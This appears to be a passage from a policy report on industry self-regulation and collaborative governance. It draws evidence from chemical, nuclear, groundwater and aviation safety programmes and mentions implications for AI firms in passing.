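The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another plant of the same firm. This is questionable for a programme partly meant to spread know-how, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on it. Together, the two studies make it hard to believe that Responsible Care reduced its members' emissions in its first decade, but it is less certain whether the programme increased them.

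The programme does seem to have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A simpler method that matches similar plants to each other gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. Both estimates favour the programme, but the true size of the effect is quite uncertain.

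One possible reason is that firms themselves benefit from avoiding accidents. The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* define a reportable accident as one that kills at least one person or puts at least three in hospital. Such an accident is hard to hide, and the firm bears much of the cost through lost production, compensation and lawsuits. It therefore has good reason to follow useful safety advice from its competitors. The firm itself gains much less from cutting a legal emission that drifts over the county.

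### Adding outside inspectors

The association began requiring outside certification in 2005 in response to its critics. Two studies have compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

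A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a small benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare. The certification requirement may also have come too late to help much, if firms had already made the cheap improvements. But the results fit the arithmetic above, which shows that a high chance of detection achieves little if the penalty is small. Auditors can also check only what the codes require. If the codes require a pollution programme but set no target, a plant can pass its audit and emit as much as before.

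### Why the nuclear operators did better

Supporters of self-regulation most often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes a transformation in the safety standards and management of the country's nuclear plants, and credits self-regulation with a surprising success. The title refers to the risk the operators shared, that an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

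INPO sends teams of experts to inspect plants. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to formal assessments with numerical grades, tough language, pressure from the rest of the industry and an effect on insurance rates. INPO keeps the assessments confidential, but chief executives have to face each other. A nuclear executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) said that when the head of INPO phones, "you call him back immediately".

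King and Lenox point to several differences between INPO and Responsible Care. INPO had far fewer members. Government regulation limited economic competition among utilities, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that spent less. And the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", stood behind INPO. Twice INPO chose to show its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then inspect the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

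Each of these differences changes a term in the model. Having few members raises d, limited competition lowers c, regular inspections raise p, and a regulator that can close a plant makes F enormous. Because these changes all have effects in the same direction, we can't tell from this case which mattered most. Frontier AI also has few firms, but they compete much more fiercely.

Rees's evidence is a detailed history with no comparison group, so it gives no effect size to set beside those for chemicals. Such an estimate is hard to obtain because almost all firms in a concentrated industry typically adopt such a programme at the same time, which leaves no control group, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in the earlier version of their paper. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which may account for part of the improvement. Wolak and Taylor, who compared how the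 nuclear and financial sectors regulate risk, still count INPO's monitoring and strong incentives among the reasons for the nuclear sector's relative success.

Not everyone thought the NRC was a serious threat to the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, collected complaints from inside the NRC. In 1987 an NRC official said the agency had given in to industry pressure and had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If so, the threat behind INPO was weaker than Rees supposed, and fear of another accident must have mattered more. It could also mean that a respected industry body makes it easier for a regulator to relax its oversight.

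The arrangement has lasted. The NRC and INPO jointly produced *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the country submitted under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, its co-chairman said the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

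In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly concludes from his research that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that clear, impartial evaluation also seems necessary.

### Threats, mandates and real commitment

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, give governments a reason to be cautious about threatening firms as loudly as possible. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked which of those that had committed themselves to self-regulation carried it out.

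Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on firms' own sense of obligation but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

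The model predicts the finding about surveillance, since watching a firm raises p, and watching its rivals makes it less costly to behave well. It does not predict the finding about explicit threats. Perhaps a firm under threat wants the inspector to go away, and gets that as soon as it makes a promise. Regulators may also save their threats for the firms they trust least, in which case the threats did not cause the failures. The study did not assign threats at random, so it can't fully separate these explanations.

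Ansell and Gash's eighth proposition is that even when a law or court requires collaboration, the parties still have to "buy in". The Workforce Investment Act of 1998, for example, required American states and localities that received federal job-training money to set up boards with public and private members. Ansell and Gash think that a mandate may be essential where incentives are weak, but they warn that it can hide a lack of commitment. For example, an employer can send someone to every board meeting without sharing anything useful about the jobs it plans to cut.

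Commitment, in Ansell and Gash's sense, includes a willingness to accept a result that a party doesn't fully support, which a rule requiring attendance can't produce. Parties are more willing to take part when they see that their participation leads to concrete results, and less willing when they suspect their role is ceremonial. Money can also help. In a comparison they cite of Indian forest and irrigation agencies, financial incentives for the agency itself were critical to successful collaboration over irrigation.

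## Unequal power, money and knowledge

A party may have good reasons to attend a forum and still have no influence on its decisions. Ansell and Gash's first proposition is that if power or resources are so unequal that important stakeholders cannot participate meaningfully, effective collaboration needs a deliberate strategy to empower and represent the weaker ones. Otherwise stronger parties can manipulate the process, and the others come to distrust it or stop trying. The proposition does not require equal power or resources, which almost no forum has.

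"Unequal power" covers several different problems. In the forum on the polluted river, the anglers might lack a vote, a paid representative, the skill to check the sewage utility's figures, or a personal contact at the state water agency. A grant would pay for the representative and perhaps for someone to check the figures, but it wouldn't give the anglers a contact at the agency.

### How strong parties get their way

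Formal authority lets a party decide what a forum discusses and who sits on it. California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act requires new local agencies to write plans that will make groundwater use sustainable within 20 years. An irrigation district, a public body that mainly supplies water to farms, can act as one of these agencies. Households that rely on their own wells have no such body. Perrone, Rohde and colleagues (2023), in *Stakeholder integration predicts better outcomes from groundwater sustainability policy*, point out that farm districts in this position can set the agenda, choose the priorities and decide whether other groups get a seat on the advisory committee or the board. A household representative who does get a seat may arrive after the main questions are settled, and the majority can outvote her.

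Unequal money and staff time take longer to have an effect. Suppose the river forum meets twice a month for two years, and each meeting takes half a day plus a day of reading, for a total of 72 working days. The utility sends a salaried engineer. The anglers' secretary gets five weeks of holiday a year, and using all of it in both years would still fall 22 days short. Delay then favours whoever likes things as they are, because every extra study burdens the anglers far more than the utility.

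Large, scattered groups have the most trouble raising money and finding representatives. Ansell and Gash cite Echeverria's criticism of a planning process on the Platte River, where conservationists had a large but diffuse constituency and developers were easier to organise. They also cite English's argument that people are harder to represent the more scattered they are and the further off the problem is. Sometimes no organisation exists to represent such groups.

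Technical knowledge gives a party control over the evidence. The utility may run the only computer model of the river. Its engineers decide which years of rainfall to put in and how much phosphorus to attribute to farms, then bring the forum three options based on those choices. The anglers can object to all three, but they can't calculate a fourth. Even a fair discussion afterwards may not undo this. In *Deliberation, Consensus, and Stakeholder Satisfaction*, Robertson and Choi (2011) simulated forums on a computer and found that the benefits of deliberation depended partly on the type of proposal that started it. Whoever can afford to write the first draft therefore has an advantage, as AI companies could on a standards committee.

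Members who have access to officials outside the forum can overturn its result. The government of Ontario tried to make policy on job training and workplace health and safety collaboratively. According to a 1998 account that Ansell and Gash cite, the privileged position of firms thwarted the attempt, because they could reach senior officials through "informal channels". An employer with that access doesn't need to answer the union's argument in the meeting, because it can object later to the official who will sign the policy. The other members then learn that their agreements don't settle the policy.

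This differs from leaving the forum for a court or a legislature, because the employer keeps its seat and its private channel of communication. The problem is also hard for outsiders to see, because the membership list and the minutes may look balanced.

### The California groundwater plans

Perrone and colleagues had unusually good data for testing whether including weaker groups makes a difference, because they compared 108 groundwater plans written under the same law. When people pump out more groundwater than rain replaces, the water table falls and shallow wells run dry. The team looked at three groups that draw on groundwater directly: farms, households with their own wells, and ecosystems such as wetlands and springs.

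They first read 162,943 pages and scored each plan from 0 to 8 on how well it integrated each group, with up to two points for each of four components.

- "Engage" asked whether the group had a designated seat on an advisory committee and on the voting board.
- "Describe" asked whether the plan set out the group's needs.
- "Analyse" asked whether the plan considered how groundwater conditions would affect the group.
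- "Act" asked whether the planned measures would support it.

Only 9% of plans scored above zero on every component for all three groups.

Each plan sets a minimum threshold at certain monitoring wells, which is the water level below which the agency expects unacceptable harm. The team counted a farm or household well as protected if it was within about 2.4 km of a monitoring well and deep enough to still reach water if the level fell to the threshold there. They applied the same test to ecosystems, using the depth of the plants' roots. Anything without a monitoring well nearby counted as unprotected.

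| | Monitoring well nearby | Protected | Protected, plans with low integration | Protected, plans with high integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm wells | 49% | 40% | 41% | 48% |
| Household wells | 49% | 37% | 26% | 47% |
| Ecosystems | 42% | 9% | 6% | 19% |

The first two columns are shares of all wells or of total ecosystem area. The last two are averages across plans, which the researchers sorted into rough thirds by each group's integration score.

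The plans left 60% of farm wells, 63% of household wells and 91% of ecosystems unprotected. Most of the unprotected wells had no monitoring well nearby. Where there was one, about four-fifths of farm wells and three-quarters of household wells were deep enough to be protected, but only about a fifth of ecosystems had deep enough roots. When the team counted monitoring wells up to 4 km away, the unprotected shares fell to 36% for farm wells and 41% for household wells, but only to 85% for ecosystems, so the finding about ecosystems is the most robust. One reason for the poor protection may be that three-quarters of the plans set their thresholds without reference to any particular group, for example at the lowest water level on record.

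Integration made a clear difference for households and ecosystems, the two groups without formal authority. Protection was about 21 percentage points higher for households, and about 12 points higher for ecosystems, in the plans that integrated them best than in those that integrated them least. Each extra point on the eight-point integration scale went with 4.3 more percentage points of protection for households and 3.0 for ecosystems. For farms, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

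Perrone and colleagues attribute the result for farms to farmers' power inside the agencies, which lets them do comparatively well whether or not anybody invites them to take part. This is plausible, and they cite interview studies that found farm interests dominating the process. But a gap that is statistically significant for households and not for farms does not prove that the two gaps differ. When the team changed the "engage" score to count farm districts on the board, a higher score went with fewer farm wells near a monitoring point. The researchers suggest that this may reflect hidden power, since fewer monitoring points make it harder to notice that farms are pumping too much.

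The plans protected 34% of household wells in communities with a median household income below 80% of the state's, against 38% elsewhere. Integration had no measurable effect in the poorer communities, but hardly any plan had integrated them well enough to test it. Small farms also scored lower than farms in general, but the researchers could not measure how well the plans protected them because there are no data on where small farms are.

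### What the correlation can show

The correlation is evidence that inclusion is not always for show. If seats and paragraphs about households were unrelated to how agencies treated households, the scores would not correlate with the thresholds.

The California evidence cannot show that inviting a group causes an agency to protect it, since a board that already cares about household wells will probably do both. The Leuphana group controlled for the lead agency's original goals, but the main California models include only the integration scores. Perrone and colleagues acknowledge that they may have omitted important variables.

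Timing is another possible explanation. The 45 plans from 2020 covered the basins in the most critical condition, and the 63 from 2022 covered basins of high and medium priority. The later plans scored higher on both integration and protection. Some of the correlation may reflect differences in the basins' condition, or what the later agencies learned from the earlier plans.

The two measures also overlap, because a plan earns points under "analyse" if the agency considered a group when it set its criteria, and those criteria include the thresholds that determine protection. For households, "analyse" and "act" were the two components that separately predicted protection, and seats did not. Protection here is also an output, a number in a plan. Whether a household still has water in 2040 depends on the agency enforcing that number.

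### Voting rules and better discussion

Because field data leave many explanations open, some researchers build artificial forums in which they control everything. Choi and Robertson (2014), in *Deliberation and Decision in Collaborative Governance*, used agent-based modelling, in which a program simulates many participants interacting under set rules. They varied the voting rule and the deliberation through which participants come to a shared understanding of the issue. They recorded how often a forum reached a decision, how acceptable the decision was on average, and how evenly that acceptability was spread.

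Two plans can have the same average rating even though one leaves a party badly off. Suppose three parties rate one plan 9, 9 and 3 out of ten, and another 7, 7 and 7. Both average 7. Choi and Robertson measure how unequal the ratings are with the standard deviation, which is about 2.8 for the first plan and zero for the second.

They conclude that deliberation helps forums to reach consensus and improves their decisions. They also see advantages in requiring a supermajority, such as two-thirds of the votes. In their model, voting rules and deliberation also affect each other. A supermajority might help weaker parties. If irrigators hold five of nine seats, for example, a simple majority lets them pass any plan they like, but a two-thirds rule forces them to win over at least one other member. Unanimity would give every member a veto, including the irrigators, who could use it to block any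 limit on pumping. Because weaker parties usually want something to change, a veto is often more useful to stronger ones.

*Distributive Justice in Collaborative Outputs* (Kim, 2024) used the same sort of simulation to compare longer discussions with ones in which participants were more willing to accept opposing views. Both could help people with minority views. Willingness to accept opposing views may help more when the minority has too few seats, and longer discussion may help more when the minority has more than its share of seats.

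An experiment with real people supports this. In *The Mode of Communication as a Driver of Sustainable and Equitable Asymmetric Common Pool Resource Use* (2023), players in unequal positions shared a resource and paid towards its upkeep. Communication raised their contributions, with or without rules that encouraged people to give reasons, consider other points of view and show respect. But a player's position mattered less only when the discussion had these rules. Players under the rules also talked more and justified themselves more.

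These studies isolate causes better than the groundwater research does, but they differ greatly from real forums. Simulated participants behave as the programmer assumes, and players in an experiment cannot bypass the process by appealing to a minister.

### Seats without control

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives. In these schemes, companies and civil society groups write standards together, for example on palm oil, cotton or private security, and set up ways to check whether members follow them. Governments sit on the governing bodies of only 40% of the schemes, so many would not count as collaborative governance. The schemes are still relevant because almost all claim to balance companies' power by giving others a seat. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began as a project at Harvard Law School, had spent a decade interviewing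 participants and reading more than 1,500 pages of procedures.

Industry and civil society both had seats in 98% of the schemes. Only 13% had seats for the people the standards were meant to protect, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine, and these people never held a majority. Civil society groups were supposed to stand in for them, but they had less money than the companies, disagreed among themselves and needed corporate votes to pass any major reform. Members who opposed a change could drag out the process until the groups ran short of resources.

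MSI Integrity links this imbalance to weak standards. Of eight prominent supply-chain schemes, more than half encouraged or mentioned fair or living wages, but only one required members to pay a living wage by a fixed date. Most of the 40 schemes required no unannounced audits.

The review concludes that the schemes have failed to protect human rights, though they can be useful for learning and building trust. Its evidence on the schemes' procedures is strong, but its evidence on their effects is thinner. Only five of the 20 oldest schemes had directly measured their effect on the people concerned in the previous five years, and the others may have had benefits that they didn't measure. The review also doesn't compare industries that had a scheme with similar ones that didn't. But it cites well-documented failures, including factories that collapsed or caught fire after passing audits, so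 it would be hard to argue that the schemes reliably prevented the worst abuses.

### Four remedies

The obvious remedy is to pay weaker groups to take part. The groundwater study has a little evidence on giving them seats, but none on paying them. A high "engage" score was associated with about 13 percentage points more protection for ecosystems, but had no separate effect for households. The case for funding therefore rests mainly on examples like the anglers' secretary, who can't spend 72 days on meetings without pay.

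Independent technical staff could give weaker groups their own figures. Plans that fully analysed how falling water levels would affect households gave them about 15 points more protection, and plans that did the same for ecosystems gave them about 16 points more. This suggests the analysis is worth having, though the measures of analysis and protection overlap. It does not show that the analyst must be independent, because the scores ignore who did the analysis. The river forum could hire one hydrologist for everybody, which is cheaper and produces a single set of figures. But if the utility dominates the forum, it will also largely decide what the hydrologist is told to do, and the anglers would do better with a small budget of their own.

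Rights to information let outsiders check what a forum has done. In California, local agencies submitted the locations and thresholds of their monitoring wells to the state, which put them online. Perrone and colleagues used this data to work out which wells might run dry. Several of the researchers belonged to advocacy groups such as Clean Water Action and The Nature Conservancy, and the team's scores informed public comments on the plans. It is unknown whether those comments improved the plans. By contrast, MSI Integrity found that only seven of the 27 schemes with a complaints procedure disclosed the outcomes of particular complaints.

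Delegated decision power has the best support, because it was the most stable predictor of strong provisions in the Leuphana group's 305 cases. But Susskind explains in *Building Consensus* that agencies carrying out a law cannot legally hand the power to set standards to an ad hoc group. They can ask a well-chosen group for a consensus proposal that fits the law, and can promise in advance to publish that proposal as their own draft.

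MSI Integrity prefers schemes designed by and for workers, with legally enforceable standards. A company that breaks such a standard has broken a contract, so workers can hold it to account without its vote. But MSI Integrity says more study is needed on whether any private scheme can protect rights effectively.

None of these remedies deals with private phone calls between the parties and officials. Officials could publish a list of their meetings with the parties, or refuse to discuss the matter outside the forum while it is sitting, but both rules would be hard to enforce.

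### Does help make weaker groups dependent?

Ansell and Gash note a worry among scholars of regulation that an agency may end up co-opting a group it empowers. Suppose the county pays the anglers' coordinator through a yearly grant. The coordinator may worry that criticizing the county's plan will put the grant at risk, even if nobody at the county has said so. The anglers soften their criticism, and the county can still point to their seat as proof that it listened.

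Weaker groups know about this risk, and Ansell, Doberstein and colleagues (2020) mention it in *Understanding inclusion in collaborative governance* as one reason these groups hesitate to join. According to MSI Integrity, some civil society groups have left individual schemes because of inaction, ineffectiveness and the resources membership required.

Good management may not be enough to prevent this problem. Ansell and colleagues compared 39 collaborations in countries from Canada to Vietnam and found that active "inclusion management" was central to how inclusive they were. This mostly means building relationships, keeping the dialogue constructive and helping the parties solve problems together. The finding is evidence that management brings people in, but it doesn't show that management keeps them independent. A convenor who can include some people can also leave out others, as Ansell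 and colleagues recognise in discussing strategic inclusion.

Funding safeguards address the worry more directly. A body with no stake in the decision could provide the money for as long as the forum lasts, and the anglers could choose their own representative. These precautions make sense, but they are based on reasoning about incentives rather than on comparisons between forums.

Staying out has drawbacks too. Where plans did little to integrate them, farms still had 41% of their wells protected, while households had only 26%. A group with no other source of influence may gain little by staying out, though this again assumes that integration is at least part of the reason wells are protected.

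Fung and Wright's deeper reply is that weaker groups need "countervailing power", a mobilised strength of their own inside the collaboration. They admit that this seems to contradict deliberation, since mobilisation suggests threats and deliberation is supposed to rely on reasons. But an anglers' club with 4,000 members who will turn up at a county hearing is much harder to co-opt than one whose only asset is a grant.

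Such a club also has more reason to walk out, and collaboration is harder when a party has a good alternative. But the utility was free to walk out from the start. If only the anglers are tied to the forum, they may be committed to it simply because they have no alternative. A county that wants both sides to bargain seriously would do better to stop the utility from dealing privately with the water agency than to ask the anglers to stop campaigning.

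## How trust is built and lost

The utility and the anglers may both have good reasons to stay in the river forum and enough money to take part properly, but the talks can still stall because each side has to guess what the other will do with what it learns. A farmer who brings her fertiliser records to a meeting helps everyone find out where the phosphorus comes from, but she also shows the state water agency which fields to inspect.

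Klijn, Sierra and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Trust on Network Performance*, define trust as a fairly stable, positive view of other parties' intentions. A party that trusts the others expects them not to take advantage of it when they could. Trust is a perception, so it can be mistaken. It also differs from the rules that encourage honest behaviour. If a contract forbids a utility to publish a farmer's records, the farmer may hand them over without trusting the utility.

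### One round of the cycle

Ansell and Gash begin their cycle with direct talks. Suppose the utility has told newspapers for years that farms pollute the river. In a meeting, its engineer can ask a farmer why he spreads manure in February and learn that his storage tank is full by then. The engineer would not learn that from an exchange of press releases. But Ansell and Gash warn that talks can also reinforce stereotypes and differences in status. The farmers may leave angrier, for example, if the engineer spends the meeting correcting their chemistry.

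Talks produce trust only if the parties then show good faith by passing up chances to take advantage of each other. When farmers bring their records to a utility, for example, the utility shows good faith by not giving them to a reporter. Building trust this way takes repeated contact, and Klijn and colleagues note that trust easily fades when the parties stop dealing with each other.

The next step is commitment, which takes more than attending meetings. Ansell and Gash cite Richard Margerum's 2002 survey of American and Australian groups, which found that members' commitment helped collaboration more than any other factor. Public agencies' commitment is often weak, especially at headquarters. For example, a local water officer may promise to write the plan into permits when her head office doesn't know the plan exists.

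Parties that commit also share responsibility for the decision with people they may have opposed for years. They can misunderstand who is responsible for what. In one sea urchin fishery, the divers thought they were assisting the fishery staff, while the staff expected the divers to lead on some decisions.

Committed parties can then work on a shared understanding. Say the utility attributes 70% of the phosphorus to farms and the farmers say 30%. They can agree to sample the river together for a year without first settling who is to blame. The samples are a small win that changes the next round of talks, because both sides now argue from the same numbers.

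The cycle can also run backwards. If the records do reach a reporter, the farmers stop bringing them, the engineers go back to their own model, and the farmers reject whatever the model shows. Ansell and Gash describe a similar spiral among parties with a history of conflict. Low trust leads to weak commitment, manipulation and dishonest communication, which confirm everyone's suspicions.

All of this comes from case studies, which make it hard to tell one step from the next. Ansell and Gash suggest surveying participants before and after a collaboration, and observing forums closely, to learn how trust and commitment form.

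### When to stay away

In Proposition 4, Ansell and Gash warn that parties with a history of antagonism need either strong mutual dependence or active repair of trust. A damaging deadlock can show the parties that they depend on each other. In one resource dispute, the leaders of two rival groups sat down together because they were "exhausted and frustrated from constant battling".

Under Proposition 7, parties with a highly antagonistic past should budget for repairing trust, and should not start collaborating if they can't justify the time and cost. If a court has given the county six months to cut phosphorus and the farmers and the utility have been suing each other for a decade, the county would do better to write the rule itself. Ansell and Gash generally advise against collaboration when an agency must act quickly. They add that time spent reaching agreement can save time later, because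 parties who agree on a plan often carry it out rapidly. So the county should also consider how much resistance its own rule would meet.

Under proposition 10, early small wins are particularly important when antagonism is high and trust will take a long time to build. If nobody can foresee any, the parties probably should not start collaborating.

Some goals can't be split into small wins. The river forum can begin with samples, then plant grass along one stream, then plant the rest. A forum on whether to build a dam can't proceed in stages like this, because a partly built dam is no use. Ansell and Gash report that the collaboration scholars Siv Vangen and Chris Huxham argue that small wins may be the wrong way to build trust when goals are ambitious and hard to split. The parties can then start by exploring together what they could gain from collaboration as a whole. That seems a weaker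 basis for trust, since nobody has yet had to keep a promise.

Ansell and Gash's Proposition 9 is that collaboration particularly suits situations that require ongoing cooperation. They reason that parties who depend heavily on each other are also more tempted to manipulate each other, and that the prospect of further dealings keeps this temptation in check. Suppose, for example, that the farmers' cooperation is worth $100,000 a year to the utility. The utility could gain $300,000 once by using their records against them, after which they would never cooperate again. If q is the chance that the forum continues for another year, the utility expects to gain $100,000 ÷ (1 − q) by staying honest. That is $200,000 if q is 50% and $1 million if q is 90%. Honesty is worth more than cheating whenever q is above two-thirds.

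Trust within one camp can also hinder collaboration. Ansell's survey of environmental groups in the San Francisco Bay Area found that closely knit cliques were less likely to favour collaborative strategies. So the farmers' long friendship with one another may not help the county much.

### Does trust cause success?

The broadest statistical evidence comes from *Do network management and trust matter for network outcomes* (George, Klijn and colleagues, 2024), which combined public administration studies containing 50 estimates of the link between network management and results and 28 of the link between trust and results. Network management means deliberate work to bring parties together and guide their dealings. Klijn and colleagues sort it into four kinds: connecting the parties, exploring ideas, setting up structures for meetings, and agreeing on rules for the process.

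Network management and trust were both associated with better results across countries, trust more strongly so. Combining several management strategies worked better than using any one alone. Trust was particularly important for process outcomes, but these include trust and satisfaction among the parties, so the correlation partly comes from measuring the same thing twice.

A bigger worry is that success may produce trust. If the river clears up because a dairy closes, the forum's members will probably think better of one another, and a survey that year will find trust and good results together. Klijn and colleagues surveyed 678 people in Taiwan, Spain and the Netherlands about planning projects, asking each person to rate both the trust in the project's network and its performance. They found a positive link between the two, but a single survey can't establish which came first.

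In an earlier Dutch survey, from 2006–07, Klijn questioned people involved in environmental projects. Trust was associated with better perceived outcomes, but its direct effect shrank once the analysis included management strategies. Another possibility is that good managers raise trust and also improve results in ways that have little to do with it.

Research outside government also links trust to better performance, with similar limits. De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie (2016), in *Trust and Team Performance*, pooled 112 studies covering 7,763 teams and found a correlation of 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation in performance. The correlation held after they added controls. But teammates usually share an employer and a goal, which farmers and utilities do not. Bai, Su and Xin (2024), in *Calculative trust, relational trust, and organizational performance*, analysed 60 studies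 of relations between organisations and distinguished two types of trust. Calculative trust rests on the judgement that a partner would lose by cheating, and relational trust on the ties between the partners. Both were associated with better performance, so a forum may be able to start with calculative trust and let relational trust grow.

The Leuphana group's database avoids part of the problem because outside raters scored both trust and the strength of the plan. The two were still linked, so trust probably does some good, though nobody knows how much. George and colleagues call for experiments and for studies that follow networks over time.

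### How American aviation learned about its mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a confidential channel through which pilots, mechanics, controllers and others report errors and hazards. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, traces it to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which revealed that people in the industry were not sharing information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started the programme in April 1975. By August it had agreed that NASA would receive the reports, because NASA could protect reporters' anonymity, which would encourage more reporting.

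The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects the identities of people who report safety problems. Suppose a pilot drops below her assigned altitude and corrects the mistake in time. She sends NASA a report with her name only on a detachable strip, which staff can use to contact her with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it to her and keep no copy. They also delete anything else that could identify her or other people in the report. NASA alerts the FAA to urgent hazards without naming anyone and publishes its findings for the whole industry.

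The first protection is that the FAA will not ask for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone. The second applies if the FAA learns of her mistake in another way, for instance from a controller. It can still find that she broke a rule, but it will impose no fine or suspension if she can prove that she reported the mistake within ten days. The stamped strip is her proof. To qualify, she must have acted inadvertently, and the FAA must have found no violation by her in the previous five years. The event must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly. NASA tells people not to submit reports of crimes or accidents, and it forwards any it receives with the names attached.

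A pilot doesn't have to think well of the FAA to report an incident, as long as she believes NASA will not keep her name. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached that confidence. A scheme for AI developers to share information about incidents would also have to settle who holds the names.

The second arrangement is closer to a collaborative forum. The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The industry members listed in CAST's overview include aircraft makers, airline associations, pilots' unions and the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, but no passenger groups.

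CAST looks for risks in shared data, works out remedies, and relies on airlines to adopt them voluntarily. Its main source is a database that pools safety information from across the industry. By 2018 the database's contributors included 46 airlines, and its data covered operators responsible for 99% of American commercial airline flying, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

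In one case, pilots reported that the system that warns them when they fly too close to the ground sometimes gave alerts they thought were wrong, and they were starting to ignore it. Analysts used the pooled data to find what caused the false alerts, CAST developed two remedies, and reports of false alerts fell. An agency that waited for accidents would have learned of this problem only after a crew ignored a true warning.

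The FAA keeps considerable power in reserve. Its inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and they can increase surveillance of an airline that hasn't. Since March 2018, every scheduled airline has had to run an approved system for finding and managing its own risks. The FAA uses legal enforcement against reckless conduct, flagrant violations or a refusal to fix a problem, and it can end an airline's right to operate. CAST, like the nuclear operators' INPO, works alongside a regulator that can shut its members down.

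### How much of the safety gain came from collaboration?

American airline travel became much safer. According to the FAA, the fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over the two decades to 2018. The FAA credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

Nobody can say how much of the decline CAST caused, because nearly all airlines took part, leaving no comparison group. The FAA also required the ground-warning equipment that nearly ended one type of crash. Two crashes alone killed 340 people in 1996, the year before CAST began, so the death rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The false alerts are better evidence, because a shared report led to a specific remedy and a measured change. They support a real contribution from collaboration, but that is a much smaller claim than crediting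 it with the whole 83% decline.

Death rates are also a noisy measure because they depend on a few rare crashes. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) recorded 101 airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, 28% fewer than in 2024. Yet total deaths on scheduled flights rose, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026).

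In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. If a billion people fly in a year, that collision alone adds 6.7 deaths per 100 million, which exceeds the upper limit of 4.4 that the FAA had set for September 2025 in the government's *Aviation Safety* goal. Investigators later found that commercial aircraft and helicopters had come close to each other at that airport more than 15,000 times in about three years, and nobody had acted on that information in time to prevent the collision.

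According to *CAST Safety Enhancements*, CAST and the other older teams have since moved into a new U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which is supposed to strengthen the sharing of data and decisions at the executive level.

### When trust turns into capture

Capture happens when a public body or forum comes to serve the interests of those it should oversee. It can grow out of the same experiences that build trust, without any bribery. An inspector who has watched an airline repeatedly admit its mistakes has some reason to check the next one less closely. The airline's staff are pleasant and well informed, and a penalty would damage a relationship that both sides value.

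In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, through a voluntary disclosure programme, that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights without the checks. An airline that disclosed a violation could escape a penalty only if it first stopped the violation, which here meant grounding the planes until mechanics had inspected them. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the planes keep flying. They made another 1,451 flights, and six of the planes turned out to have cracks.

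Two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, took the matter to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA office had become too collaborative with Southwest. The airline's manager for regulatory compliance was a former FAA inspector. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest later settled for $7.5 million.

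Like the NASA system, the disclosure programme protects those who come forward, but NASA doesn't supervise airlines. In the disclosure programme, the FAA office that received a report also judged it, and then had to keep working with the airline. The inspector general recommended moving supervisors periodically and giving inspectors an independent body to hear their concerns, both of which would bring in people with no stake in the relationship between the office and the airline.

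A second failure shows why falling American death rates were not enough to establish that the FAA's oversight worked. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the FAA. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. Because both crashes happened abroad, they don't appear in the figures for deaths in the United States. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had failed in its oversight.

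### When open conflict helps

Boutris and Peters improved oversight by breaking up a comfortable relationship. Researchers on collaboration mostly describe milder conflicts. The Policy & Politics review of 62 studies found many minor disagreements over responsibilities, wording or priorities. Conflicts arose mainly in local forums and early on, while the parties were still defining the issue and their roles.

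Forums usually handle such disagreements well. Facilitators, consensus-building and learning from experience all help, and a good leader can turn a dispute into joint problem-solving. If a farmer objects that a ten-metre strip of grass would take up half a narrow field, the forum may adopt a better rule that varies the width with the slope.

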